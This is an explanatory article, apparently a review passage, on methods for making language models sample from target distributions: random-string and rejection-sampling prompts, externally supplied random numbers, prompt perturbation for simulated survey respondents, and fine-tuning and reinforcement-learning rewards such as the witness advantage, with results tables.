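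| Model | 30/70, plain | 30/70, string | Nine options, plain | Nine options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 | 297.3 | 44.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |
| o4-mini-high | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |
| Pseudo-random generator | 1.9 | 1.9 | 13.7 | 13.7 |

GPT-4o scored 117.3 on the plain request in all ten runs, which is exactly what a model that always answers tails would score. The string prompt lowered its score to 9.6, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 13 percentage points, compared with 6 for the generator. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer, came close to the generator on both targets.

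This seems to conflict with Jang and colleagues' tests, also on GPT-4o, in which algorithmic reasoning failed. In those tests, the model compared a made-up decimal with 0.7. The difference is probably how much of the made-up text affects the result. Whether a decimal exceeds 0.7 depends almost entirely on its first digit, and GPT-4o never started with a high one. A sum of character codes depends equally on every character, so a habitual opening matters much less. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports a failure like the one with decimals, in which models that had to invent their own seed for a random number generator chose certain seeds more often than others.

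A model can still spoil the method by taking a shortcut. Misaki and Akiba describe a failure in which QwQ-32B used only the beginning of its strings, which tended to be the same. DeepSeek-R1 mostly chose sounder rules. It usually added up the character codes when the target probabilities were equal, and often computed a rolling hash when they were not. A rolling hash multiplies each code by a power of some base before adding, so the order of the characters also affects the result.

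More reasoning seems to help. When the researchers let s1.1-32B think for up to 30,000 tokens instead of 512, the integers it picked from 0 to 127 became much more uniform. They also had it write 100 strings one after another at temperature 0, found that longer reasoning made the strings more complex, and concluded that reasoning can supply entropy without random decoding. That conclusion goes too far, because a complex string can still be the same every time, as the digits of pi are. At temperature 0, repeating the same call would give essentially the same string and therefore the same answer.

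Baldelli and colleagues retested the string prompt on models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. It could beat a plain request when the model reliably followed the procedure, but they call it "brittle, model-dependent, and more expensive per sample". Model size may explain the difference, since Misaki and Akiba warn that models below about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong. The new targets were also harder, and included bell curves with several peaks. On present evidence, the method works well for a capable reasoning model choosing from a short list of options, but is risky otherwise.

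Where the string prompt works, it is useful for more than coin flips. Misaki and Akiba had a model play rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns, with 100 games against each. The programs could see all earlier moves, but the model saw none. The model broke even on average with the string prompt, which is the expected result for a random player. It did worse with a plain instruction to play randomly, and it lost consistently when it was free to choose any strategy.

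They also tested a version of the prompt on NoveltyBench's 100 hand-written requests, with eight answers from DeepSeek-R1 to each. The number of different answers rose from 4.70 to 6.19, compared with 5.63 for paraphrased prompts and 5.57 when the temperature was raised from 0.6 to 1. The higher temperature scored slightly better on utility, which also counts quality, at 6.03 against 5.92 for the prompt. For creative requests, DeepSeek-R1 tended to write a template and use different parts of the string to fill in each element, such as the setting or the main character.

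### Accepting and rejecting an outside coin

Rejection sampling is an old statistical method for turning easy draws into the draws someone wants, by throwing some of them away. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, put it into words so that a language model could carry out part of it. For a coin that should give 1 with probability 0.3, it works like this:

1. A program flips a fair coin and gets 0 or 1.
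2. The prompt describes the target and the fair coin, states the result of the flip, and asks the model to accept or reject it.
3. If the model accepts, the result becomes the answer. If it rejects, the program flips again and makes a new call.

The fair coin gives too many 1s, so the model should keep every 0 and only some of the 1s. In general, it should accept a result x with probability

A(x) = P(x) / (M·Q(x)),

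where P is the target, Q is the fair coin, and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). Here M is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so A(0) is 1 and A(1) is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Half the flips are 0s, and the model keeps them all. Of the other half it keeps 43%, or 21% of all flips. The 1s therefore make up 0.21/0.71 = 30% of the accepted results. Each answer takes 1.4 calls on average, and no target needs more than 2.

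The researchers tested targets from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point, with 100 draws for each target. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct missed the target by about 20 points on average when it made the draws directly, and by 6 with rejection sampling. A perfect sampler would miss by about 3. GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B also improved, and the error usually fell by more than half.

Rewording the direct request was much less dependable. Stating the probabilities of both 0 and 1, rather than just the probability of 1, cut Llama's error from 25 points to 12, but two of the other models did best with a wording that gave only one probability. Asking for longer reasoning, up to 500 words, had no consistent effect.

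It is odd that rejection sampling works, since accepting a 1 with probability 0.43 is the same kind of task as answering 1 with probability 0.3. Part of the explanation is that the model can always accept the likelier result, which requires no randomness, and can accept everything when the target is a fair coin. Rejection sampling also shrinks the model's errors on the less likely result. If the model accepts 53% of the 1s instead of 43%, the final share of 1s is about 35% instead of 30%, so an error of ten points becomes one of less than five.

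The method can't fully correct a model whose decisions never vary. If the model treats 43% as "never", it rejects every 1 and always ends up with 0, as before. Its average miss over all the targets would still fall to about 14 points, from 25 without the method, because the program's coin supplies some of the randomness. Llama's average miss of 6 points is well below that, so its decisions to accept or reject must have varied in roughly the right way.

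To separate the prompt's effect from that of the outside coin, Xiao and colleagues fixed the proposed result at 1 and used the model's decision to accept or reject as the draw. Llama's average miss was then 12 points, so the wording alone helped. But the model often got the arithmetic wrong because it left out M. When the prompt made it calculate the acceptance probability correctly, the miss rose to 18 points, almost as bad as direct sampling. After calculating an acceptance probability of 0.43, the model may choose the likelier option, as it usually does, while an incorrect calculation may leave the decision more open. Xiao and colleagues don't settle this, but they attribute most of the improvement to the algorithm.

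### Random numbers in the prompt

A program can also supply all the randomness. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, the prompt included a random number between 0 and 1 and an instruction to use it to draw from a target distribution. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, Qwen3-32B multiplied the number by 7, got 4.48, rounded down to 4 and chose purple, which was item 4 counting from zero. For a bell curve with a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 1, it found the point with 2.5% of the curve below it. That point is about 1.96 standard deviations below the mean, so the model answered −24.96.

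Once the prompt contains the random number, only one answer is correct. The target then applies to each response rather than to the distribution of responses, so anyone can check an answer by redoing the arithmetic, and the model doesn't have to supply any variety itself. Jang and colleagues' failed procedure used the same kind of rule, but crucially, GPT-4o had to invent the number.

The remaining difficulty is arithmetic, and it depends on the model's size. For a uniform digit, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the goodness-of-fit test, while the 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameter models failed. For a bell curve, only models with at least 8 billion parameters passed. The four larger models all had a p-value of 0.23 for the digit, presumably because they all converted the supplied numbers correctly and so gave identical answers. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* also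 reports good results for an uneven choice among four directions and for a curve with two peaks.

Misaki and Akiba replaced the random string the model writes with one from an outside source. A new outside string on every call improved DeepSeek-R1's draws, but the model's own strings worked better on uneven targets. Misaki and Akiba suggest that the model writes strings whose length and characters suit its arithmetic. A shorter outside string, or a plain number, might work as well as the model's own.

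### Simulated generators and real ones

A pseudo-random number generator is a program that uses fixed arithmetic to turn a starting number, called a seed, into numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same numbers. A model can work through that arithmetic in writing. When *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* gave models a generator's code and a seed but no way to run the code, Qwen3-8B computed the correct digit 97.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%, and Qwen3-1.7B only 21.3%. Sampling from a bell curve was harder because the method needs two random numbers, and computing the second required the models to multiply numbers too large for them.

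Although the arithmetic is impressive, this is a poor way to get a random number. The program has to supply a different seed for every call, and if it can do that, it can usually supply the random number itself. The model also has to write out a long calculation that a computer would finish in well under a millisecond.

Letting the model run code is cheaper, but it doesn't guarantee random results. Gemini models with access to Python reliably called the standard random-integer function without setting a seed, which is normally good practice, but their answers were badly skewed. Each call started a fresh copy of the sandbox (the closed environment that runs the code), and the researchers suspect that something in it fixed the seed. Adding an instruction to seed the generator from the current time solved the problem for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the seeding line,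 and calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers. The paper proposes a sampling tool that remembers its state between calls. Until a developer has such a tool, it's worth calling the sandbox a few hundred times and counting the results to check for skew.

### When a program can make the draw

If someone can write the distribution down, a random number generator takes less computation than any of these prompts and its draws are exact, as Baldelli and colleagues point out. A program that needs 1,000 quiz questions with evenly spread answers can also use one, drawing a letter before each call and telling the model to make that option the correct one. It can choose a coat colour, a height and a gender in the same way before requesting an image prompt, so that each call specifies a target for a single response.

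When the model is the only source for a distribution, it can write out the probabilities and a program can sample from them. Any errors in those probabilities will carry over to the samples.

Code is less useful when nobody can list the valid answers, as with good short stories or plausible excuses for being late. A program can randomly pick some ingredients, such as a place and a profession, and leave the rest to the model, but the results may be repetitive in every other respect, including ones the programmer didn't think of. Giving the model a random string to interpret has an advantage here, because it leaves the choice of what to vary to the model.

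Code also can't help if the model doesn't identify the task as one that needs randomness. The Gemini models that kept making C the correct answer were asked for a multiple-choice question, with no mention of where the answer should go. Nothing in such a request would obviously prompt a model to call a random number generator. The same applies to the start-up that should have chosen its product at random.

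### Varying the prompt for simulated respondents

When a language model simulates survey respondents, each call has to represent one person. GPT-4o usually gave the same answer each time a persona was asked the same question. Jang and colleagues tried to make the answers vary with Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, named after the lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced this kind of persona poll. On each call, a program picks one of four orders for the answer options, one of three ways to phrase the question and one of three places to put the persona. This gives 36 versions of the prompt without adding any calls.

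Over 100 questions, the new method reduced the average TV distance to the real survey from 0.46 to 0.36, or by 21%. On a subset of 20 questions, it reduced the distance by 0.112, while raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced it by 0.015 and changing only spaces, punctuation and a prefix left it almost unchanged. The new method also reduced the distance for three smaller open models, by 0.16 to 0.18.

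Whether this counts as sampling depends on what the draws are supposed to come from. If the program picks among the versions evenly, the probability of an answer is

P(answer) = (1/36) × Σ P(answer | version k).

Suppose a persona always answers "agree" to 27 of the versions and always "disagree" to the other nine. It will then agree in 75% of calls, even though the model always gives the same answer to a given version. The calls are independent draws from an average over prompts, and their randomness comes from the program. The 75% depends on how many wordings lead the model to agree. It has no necessary connection to the share of real people who agree, and a different set of wordings could have given 60%.

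The average could still carry some information about opinion. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that almost any spread would reduce the error of a model that barely varies, so they checked whether the new variation had the right structure. The difference between Democratic and Republican personas became more strongly correlated with the real difference, rising from 0.57 to 0.68, and it had the right direction on 76% of questions, up from 64%. On two Qwen models, the pooled answers were also slightly closer to the distribution that the model itself described than to an even spread over the options, with distances of 0.29 and 0.36 for one model and 0.38 and 0.45 for the other.

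So the method adds more than noise, but part of its effect probably comes just from flattening the answers. Misaki and Akiba's comparison supports this. They tried 50 paraphrases with shuffled options on DeepSeek-R1, for targets stated in the prompt. This came close to their string method when all options should be equally likely, and did worse when one should dominate. Shuffling removes a preference for the first or third option, as an even target requires, but it doesn't make the model give one answer nine times as often as another.

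For a population estimate, GPT-4o's single written forecast remains better, with an error of 0.22. A simulation that needs an answer from each respondent could combine the two approaches. The model would forecast how people like a given persona would divide among the possible answers, and a program would draw one answer from that forecast. The draw would follow the forecast's probabilities exactly, so any remaining error would come from the forecast, whose accuracy for such narrow groups would need to be checked first.

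## Training a model to match a distribution

Training can correct a model's skewed answer probabilities, while prompts, decoding settings and outside random numbers work around them without changing the model's weights. If training succeeds, a plain request for a 70/30 choice between A and B gives A in about 70% of calls, with no random string in the prompt and no program to make the draw.

### Two early methods

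In 2021, Khalifa and colleagues trained language models to meet requirements on their output as a whole, such as the share of texts with some attribute. Suppose 10% of the biographies a model writes are about women, and a developer wants 50%. Many distributions would meet this target, including one that repeats a single woman's biography half the time. Khalifa and colleagues aim for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. This distribution comes from multiplying the probability of every biography of a woman by 9 and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. Biographies of women then make up half the total, because 0.1 × 9 equals the 0.9 for the other biographies. The relative frequencies within each group stay the same.

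This method trains the target into the model instead of stating it in the prompt, so a developer who later wanted to change the target from 50% to 30% would have to train the model again.

In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on requests for random answers, such as names and numbers. They trained the models to bring the probabilities of all the valid answers closer to a target, such as an even spread. The training made at most 50 updates to a small add-on, and they reported little change on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. Baldelli and colleagues later tried this method on a wider set of distributions, and it improved three of the four models they tested.

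### Why single draws can teach a distribution

A training example that pairs a coin-flip request with the answer "heads" contains no information about a 70/30 split. A large set of such examples does, and the standard loss for language models makes use of it. The loss on one example is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the example's answer. If the answers come from a target distribution q, the average loss is

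L = −Σ q(x) log p(x) = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

The first term, the entropy of the target, doesn't depend on the model. The second is 0 when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the average loss is lowest when the model matches the target exactly.

For the 70/30 coin, a model that gives heads a probability of p has an average loss of −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). The slope is zero where 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7 and a loss of 0.61. The loss is 0.69 for a model that gives each side half the time, and 1.39 for one that gives heads 99% of the time, because that model has a high loss on every tail in the training data.

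### Soft and hard targets

Baldelli and colleagues call their approach calibration fine-tuning. They wrote 1,988 prompts, each a request for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters, such as a bell curve with a certain mean. The prompts cover 24 families of distribution. For continuous families, they replaced the infinite range of values with a long list of decimals, so that every answer had a definite probability.

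Their hard-target version trains on ordinary examples, each with one number drawn from the distribution. Every prompt appears 16 times in each of two passes through the data, with a fresh draw each time. Those 32 draws per prompt are far too few to show the shape of a distribution with thousands of possible values, so the model must also learn from what the prompts have in common.

The soft-target version gives the model probabilities instead of draws, and these must be next-token probabilities. They are easy to calculate with a prefix tree, which groups answers that begin with the same tokens, and the rule that gave the digit probabilities for a number from 1 to 100. Training draws an answer at random, follows its path through the tree, and at each step reduces the KL divergence between the target probabilities and the model's.

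Training on soft targets and training on hard targets have the same ideal solution. A soft-target example contains more information, and Baldelli and colleagues used 189 updates for soft targets, compared with 1,988 for hard targets. When they gave both versions the same number of updates, the results were statistically indistinguishable. This is useful because hard targets are much simpler to prepare and don't require anyone to write the distribution down. For example, they could be a set of real survey answers, since each answer is a draw from an unknown distribution of opinion.

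In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2026) also fine-tune on samples, aiming to cover the full range of suitable answers. Their collection of tasks, the Spectrum Suite, includes opinion surveys and reading preferences as well as coin flips and other mathematical distributions.

### Twelve models on twelve new families

Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters and tested them on 12 families of distributions that were not in the training data, using three parameter settings for each family. Some were close relatives of the training families, such as a bell curve with its ends cut off. Others were quite new, including one with four separate peaks, when no training family had more than one peak inside its range.

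They made 1,000 separate calls for each setting, with reasoning switched off. The table gives the Wasserstein distance from the target, divided by the width of the middle 90% of the target so that families with different scales can be compared.

| Model | Original | Soft targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.590 | 0.242 | 0.287 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.332 | 0.154 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
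| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.112 |

Across all the models, training cut the error by a median factor of two to four, but the trained models are still far from fair sampling. For a bell curve, a perfect sampler would have an error of only about 0.01 with 1,000 draws.

Better formatting can't explain the gains, because Qwen3-14B already gave a valid number in 95.5% of calls before training, and its error still fell by more than half. The gains also don't depend on the exact wording of the training prompts. Baldelli and colleagues tried four rewordings, and each trained version did better on its worst rewording than the original model did on its best.

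A single extreme number can dominate the measure. The original GPT-OSS-20B once answered with a number around 10³¹ when the target had a mean of 1. The researchers report medians across families, which removes most of this effect, but they estimate that such answers still roughly doubled GPT-OSS-20B's original score.

On Baldelli and colleagues' own benchmark, the 2024 method's next-token error was 2.7 to 5.7 times as high as their method's, despite seven times as many updates. But on the 2024 paper's benchmark, with neither method trained on the task being tested, each did better on two of the four models. Some of the newer method's advantage therefore probably comes from training on prompts that resemble its own test.

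### From numbers to cities and weekdays

A random number generator can already sample from named distributions, so the training is more valuable if it also helps with requests whose valid answers nobody has listed. Baldelli and colleagues tested this with 102 requests, such as for a random city, animal or musical instrument, and ran each one 100 times.

The share of different answers rose for eight of the 12 models, typically by a factor of two to seven. Gemma 3 27B had given one of its four favourite cities in 74% of calls, which fell to 15% after soft-target training and 24% after hard-target training. Qwen3-14B had answered Wednesday in 80% of requests for a random weekday, and after training its most common answer made up about 40%. An even spread would give each day 14%, or 20% if only Monday to Friday count as weekdays, so training on numbers made the answers more varied but not uniform.

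The transfer doesn't always happen. Among the other four models, Gemma 3 1B hardly changed, while the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models gave fewer distinct answers than before. For the smaller Llama model, the share fell from 52.5% to about 18%.

On NoveltyBench, which scores variety and quality together, utility rose for eight models. GPT-OSS-20B was the clearest exception. Its answers became more varied, but many of the new ones were worse, so its utility fell from 3.79 to 2.18 with soft targets and to 2.62 with hard ones.

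Baldelli and colleagues also repeated Zhao and colleagues' test in which models write medical quiz questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Most models came closer to an even spread, but the improvement from soft targets was statistically significant for only four. Soft-target training also made seven models worse at writing questions in the required format, and two of the smallest models produced no usable questions. These results are weaker evidence of transfer than the city results, and the task is closer to what a developer would want because the random choice is part of a longer text.

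### Why one score for a whole group fails

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers, because it scores the answers the model generates. Arabi and colleagues use GRPO, which generates a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each one and subtracts the group's mean from each score. Training then makes answers that scored above the mean more likely and the others less likely.

The model learns nothing from the obvious reward for a distributional target, which compares the frequencies in the group with the requested ones and gives every answer the resulting score. If a group's TV distance is 0.20, for example, each answer gets −0.20. The mean is also −0.20, so subtracting it leaves every answer with 0. The same happens however good or bad the group is. Arabi and colleagues confirmed this in a ten-step trial, in which the update was zero at every step.

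They then tried to fix this by generating 256 answers, splitting them into four subgroups of 64, and giving each answer its subgroup's score minus the average score of the four subgroups. This produces a training signal, but a poor one, because when a subgroup has too many heads, its tails get the same penalty as its heads.

The repaired score can also favour collapse, because it includes sampling noise. Suppose one outcome should occur 90% of the time and 64 rare outcomes should share the other 10% equally. A model that always gives the common outcome has a TV distance of exactly 0.100 in every subgroup. A perfect sampler averages 0.106, which is slightly worse, because 64 draws can't reproduce so many tiny probabilities.

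### A reward for each answer

Arabi and colleagues derive a better reward from the squared distance between the model's distribution p and the target q:

D = Σ (p(x) − q(x))².

D is 0 only when the two distributions match. Its slope with respect to p(x) is 2(p(x) − q(x)), so D falls fastest when each p(x) changes in proportion to q(x) − p(x).

Reinforcement learning increases the expected reward, Σ p(x) r(x). If the rewards stay fixed during an update, the slope of this sum with respect to p(x) is just r(x). An update that increases the expected reward will therefore also reduce D if each answer earns

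r(x) = 2(q(x) − p(x)).

The reward is positive for answers the model gives too rarely and negative for answers it gives too often. It changes as the model changes, and reaches zero for every answer when the frequencies match the target. With a fixed reward for each answer, the optimal policy would be to always give the highest-reward answer.

The training program doesn't know p(x), so it has to estimate it from the group. Take one answer, x, and let f(x) be the share of the *other* answers in the group that are the same. The others are independent draws from the model, so f(x) equals p(x) on average. The reward becomes

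r = 2(q(x) − f(x)).

Arabi and colleagues call this the witness advantage, after the witness function, a statistical tool that shows where two distributions differ.

Including the answer itself in the share would make the model tend towards a distribution that is slightly too concentrated. In a group of G answers, the share would become 1/G + f(x)(G − 1)/G. The constant 1/G has no effect on average, but the factor (G − 1)/G weakens the penalty on common answers.

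Suppose the target is 70% heads, and a group of ten answers contains nine heads and one tail.

| | Each of the nine heads | The one tail |
|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Share among the other nine answers | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0/9 = 0 |
| Reward | −0.38 | +0.60 |
| Reward minus the group mean of −0.28 | −0.10 | +0.88 |

All ten answers came from the same bad group, but they now get different rewards. Training on each of the nine heads answers makes heads a little less likely, and training on the one tails answer makes tails much more likely.

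Subtracting the group mean brings back a small bias, since each answer affects the rewards of the others and so affects the mean. Arabi and colleagues work out where this bias would take a model that can produce any distribution. With n possible outcomes, none of them too rare, the probability of x ends up at

((G − 1)q(x) − 1/n)/(G − 2).

For the 70/30 coin, this gives 72.5% heads with groups of ten and 70.3% with groups of 64. With groups of two, the formula doesn't apply, and training would push the model to answer heads every time. The method therefore needs reasonably large groups, and most of the experiments used 64.

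### Frequency penalties and sign-only rewards

*Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Anschel et al., 2025) introduces GAPO, which has a similar penalty for common answers. The reward for each answer is 1 + 1/N minus that answer's share of the group, where N is the number of valid options. This pushes the model towards an even spread, which suits a request for a random US state but not a request for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If a group contains exactly seven heads and three tails, each head gets a reward of 0.8 and each tail gets 1.2, so training moves the model from the requested split towards 50/50.

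GAPO also includes each answer when it calculates that answer's share. The analysis by Arabi and colleagues implies that this does little harm when the target is uniform, though they treat it as a flaw. The resulting bias exaggerates differences between the target probabilities, which are all equal in a uniform target.

Arabi and colleagues' reward includes both the direction and the size of the error. To see whether the size matters, they tested a version that gives +1 to answers that are too rare among the rest of the group and −1 to answers that are too common. For most targets, this version worked about as well as the full reward. On the training targets outside one family, its final median TV distance was 0.151, compared with 0.132 for the full reward.

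The exception was the Zipf family, which has a few common outcomes and a long tail of rare ones. There the sign-only reward ended at 0.60 and the full reward at 0.10, because a group of 64 answers can't measure small probabilities. If an outcome should occur once in 1,000 calls, its share of the 63 other answers is either 0, which is too low, or at least 1/63 (1.6%), which is too high. The sign-only reward would be the same if the target were once in 100 calls. It stays positive on average until the model's probability of giving that outcome, p, reaches about 1.1%, where (1 − p)⁶³ falls to one half. That is roughly ten times the 0.1% target.

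The full reward uses the same crude counts but avoids this problem. An outcome earns only 2 × 0.001 when it is absent from the other answers and loses about 0.03 when it appears in them once. These amounts balance on average when the outcome occurs at its target rate.

A sign-only reward can still be reasonable for simple targets. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) effectively used one to make 50% or 5% of a model's outputs have a certain property. Their groups had at least 500 answers, so even a 5% outcome would appear about 25 times.

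### How much the witness advantage helps

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 targets from five families, including coins and Zipf distributions. A run took about an hour on one GPU. They also trained a copy of the model with log loss (cross-entropy) on the exact target probabilities. The first three rows of the table give the median excess TV.

| | Untrained | Log loss | Witness advantage |
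|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets, without Zipf | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| New parameters, without Zipf | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

Log loss did better on the families in the training data, but the witness advantage did slightly better on new families and left the model's other abilities almost unchanged. For a coin that should land heads once in 200 flips, training lowered the model's probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still about eight times too high.

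Most of the 36% improvement on new families came from families similar to those in the training data. The error on the logarithmic series, which has the same falling shape as a geometric distribution, dropped from 0.606 to 0.139. But the error on the number of empty boxes after balls land in them at random rose slightly, from 0.615 to 0.623.

Another experiment makes the pooled figure look even less informative. When the researchers trained the model on a single geometric distribution, its error on new families fell to 0.397, lower than the 0.447 it reached after training on all five families with the same prompt format. But the model trained on one distribution had mostly learned one shape. It did worse than the untrained model on two of the five new families, and it did badly on geometric distributions whose parameter was far from the one in training. The model trained on all five families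 improved on every new family, which is better evidence of a general skill.

The case against group scores is also weaker on new families. The repaired group score did not change the median error on the non-Zipf training targets, but it removed 25% to 31% of the error on new families. The witness advantage removed 34% to 39% in matching runs, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped at every group size. The derivation is a good reason to prefer a reward for each answer, and the training results support it. However, these experiments don't show a clear advantage on unfamiliar distributions.

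A reward for variety alone made matters worse. It raised the median error on the non-Zipf training targets from 0.477 to 0.663.

### Opinions, urns and pairs

The results were better on tasks with only a few options. Arabi and colleagues trained the same small model on two tasks from the Spectrum Suite. In one, the prompt describes an urn of coloured balls, and the model outputs one draw. In the other, the prompt gives the distribution of answers to an opinion question in a particular country, and the model outputs one answer. They then tested the model on new prompts of both kinds and on a third task, not in the training data, about the book preferences of demographic groups.

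| Median excess TV | Untrained, 1.5B | Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | Trained, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Opinion questions | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Book preferences | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Urns and opinions, without stated probabilities | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The last row is the most interesting for simulated surveys because its prompts left out the probabilities, so the model had to infer them from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country. The training still removed 56% to 69% of the error. Apparently, a model trained to sample from stated distributions can use some of that skill on distributions it has to estimate. The result combines urns, where the estimate is simple arithmetic, with opinions, where it takes knowledge of the country, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for opinions alone.

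In another task, the prompt named a parent and its children and asked for a random pair of siblings. Eight children make 28 possible pairs, which the model had to work out itself because the prompt didn't list them. Training reduced the error from 0.568 to 0.358 and raised the share of valid pairs that appeared at least once in 500 calls from 71% to 93%.

### What the training costs

The two studies report different side effects of log loss, probably because their training recipes differed. Arabi and colleagues' log-loss model lost ten points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Baldelli and colleagues' models gained slightly on average. Arabi and colleagues updated every weight with no penalty for moving away from the original model, and they acknowledge that they hadn't tuned this recipe to protect other abilities. Baldelli and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only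 a small adapter. The ten-point loss is therefore weak evidence against log loss, and it may make the witness advantage look better by comparison than it is.

Arithmetic is a more serious concern. Baldelli and colleagues found a substantial drop on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and this was the clearest consistent decline in their tests. They suspect the training teaches models to give short answers without working through a problem first. On a combined score for five general tests, most models did best before training, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.463 to 0.332 with soft targets. Some larger models improved, including Qwen3-14B, which rose from 0.682 to 0.719. Hard targets often lowered scores less than soft ones, but Baldelli and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison because the two versions had very different numbers of updates.

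After soft-target training, 11 of the 12 models predicted ordinary writing as well as before or better. If the training had simply made every next token more random, their predictions should have become worse.

Arabi and colleagues report only MMLU and IFEval, so their results can't show whether the witness advantage avoids the loss in arithmetic. Their training answers were also short, at no more than 24 tokens, and a model could plausibly learn the same habit from them. The opinion and urn training lowered MMLU by 2.1 points.

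### Larger models and free text

Neither study tests a frontier model. The largest model in either study has 27 billion parameters, and the results for the witness advantage come from a single model with 1.5 billion. In Baldelli and colleagues' tests, larger models kept their general abilities better, with GPT-OSS-20B as the main exception, but this is weak evidence of what would happen at a much larger scale.

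The studies also train models to answer immediately, while many current models reason first. Soft targets are hard to apply to models that reason first, because the reasoning may already have determined the answer before the model writes it. The witness advantage depends only on the final answer, so in principle it could train the reasoning as well.

Free text is a harder problem. The witness advantage counts identical answers, and two stories are almost never identical. The share of matching answers would be zero for every story in the group, so the reward would say nothing about which kinds of story are too common. Arabi and colleagues suggest replacing exact matches with a measure of similarity and describing the target through examples. The reward for a story x would then be

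r(x) = 2 × (average similarity of x to the target examples − average similarity of x to the other stories in the group).

This version, which the paper leaves as future work, reduces to the original reward when the measure of similarity is exact matching. To use it, a developer would need a set of examples in the right proportions and a measure of similarity that reflects what readers notice. If the measure treated two versions of the same plot as different stories, the model could earn a higher reward just by changing the characters' names.
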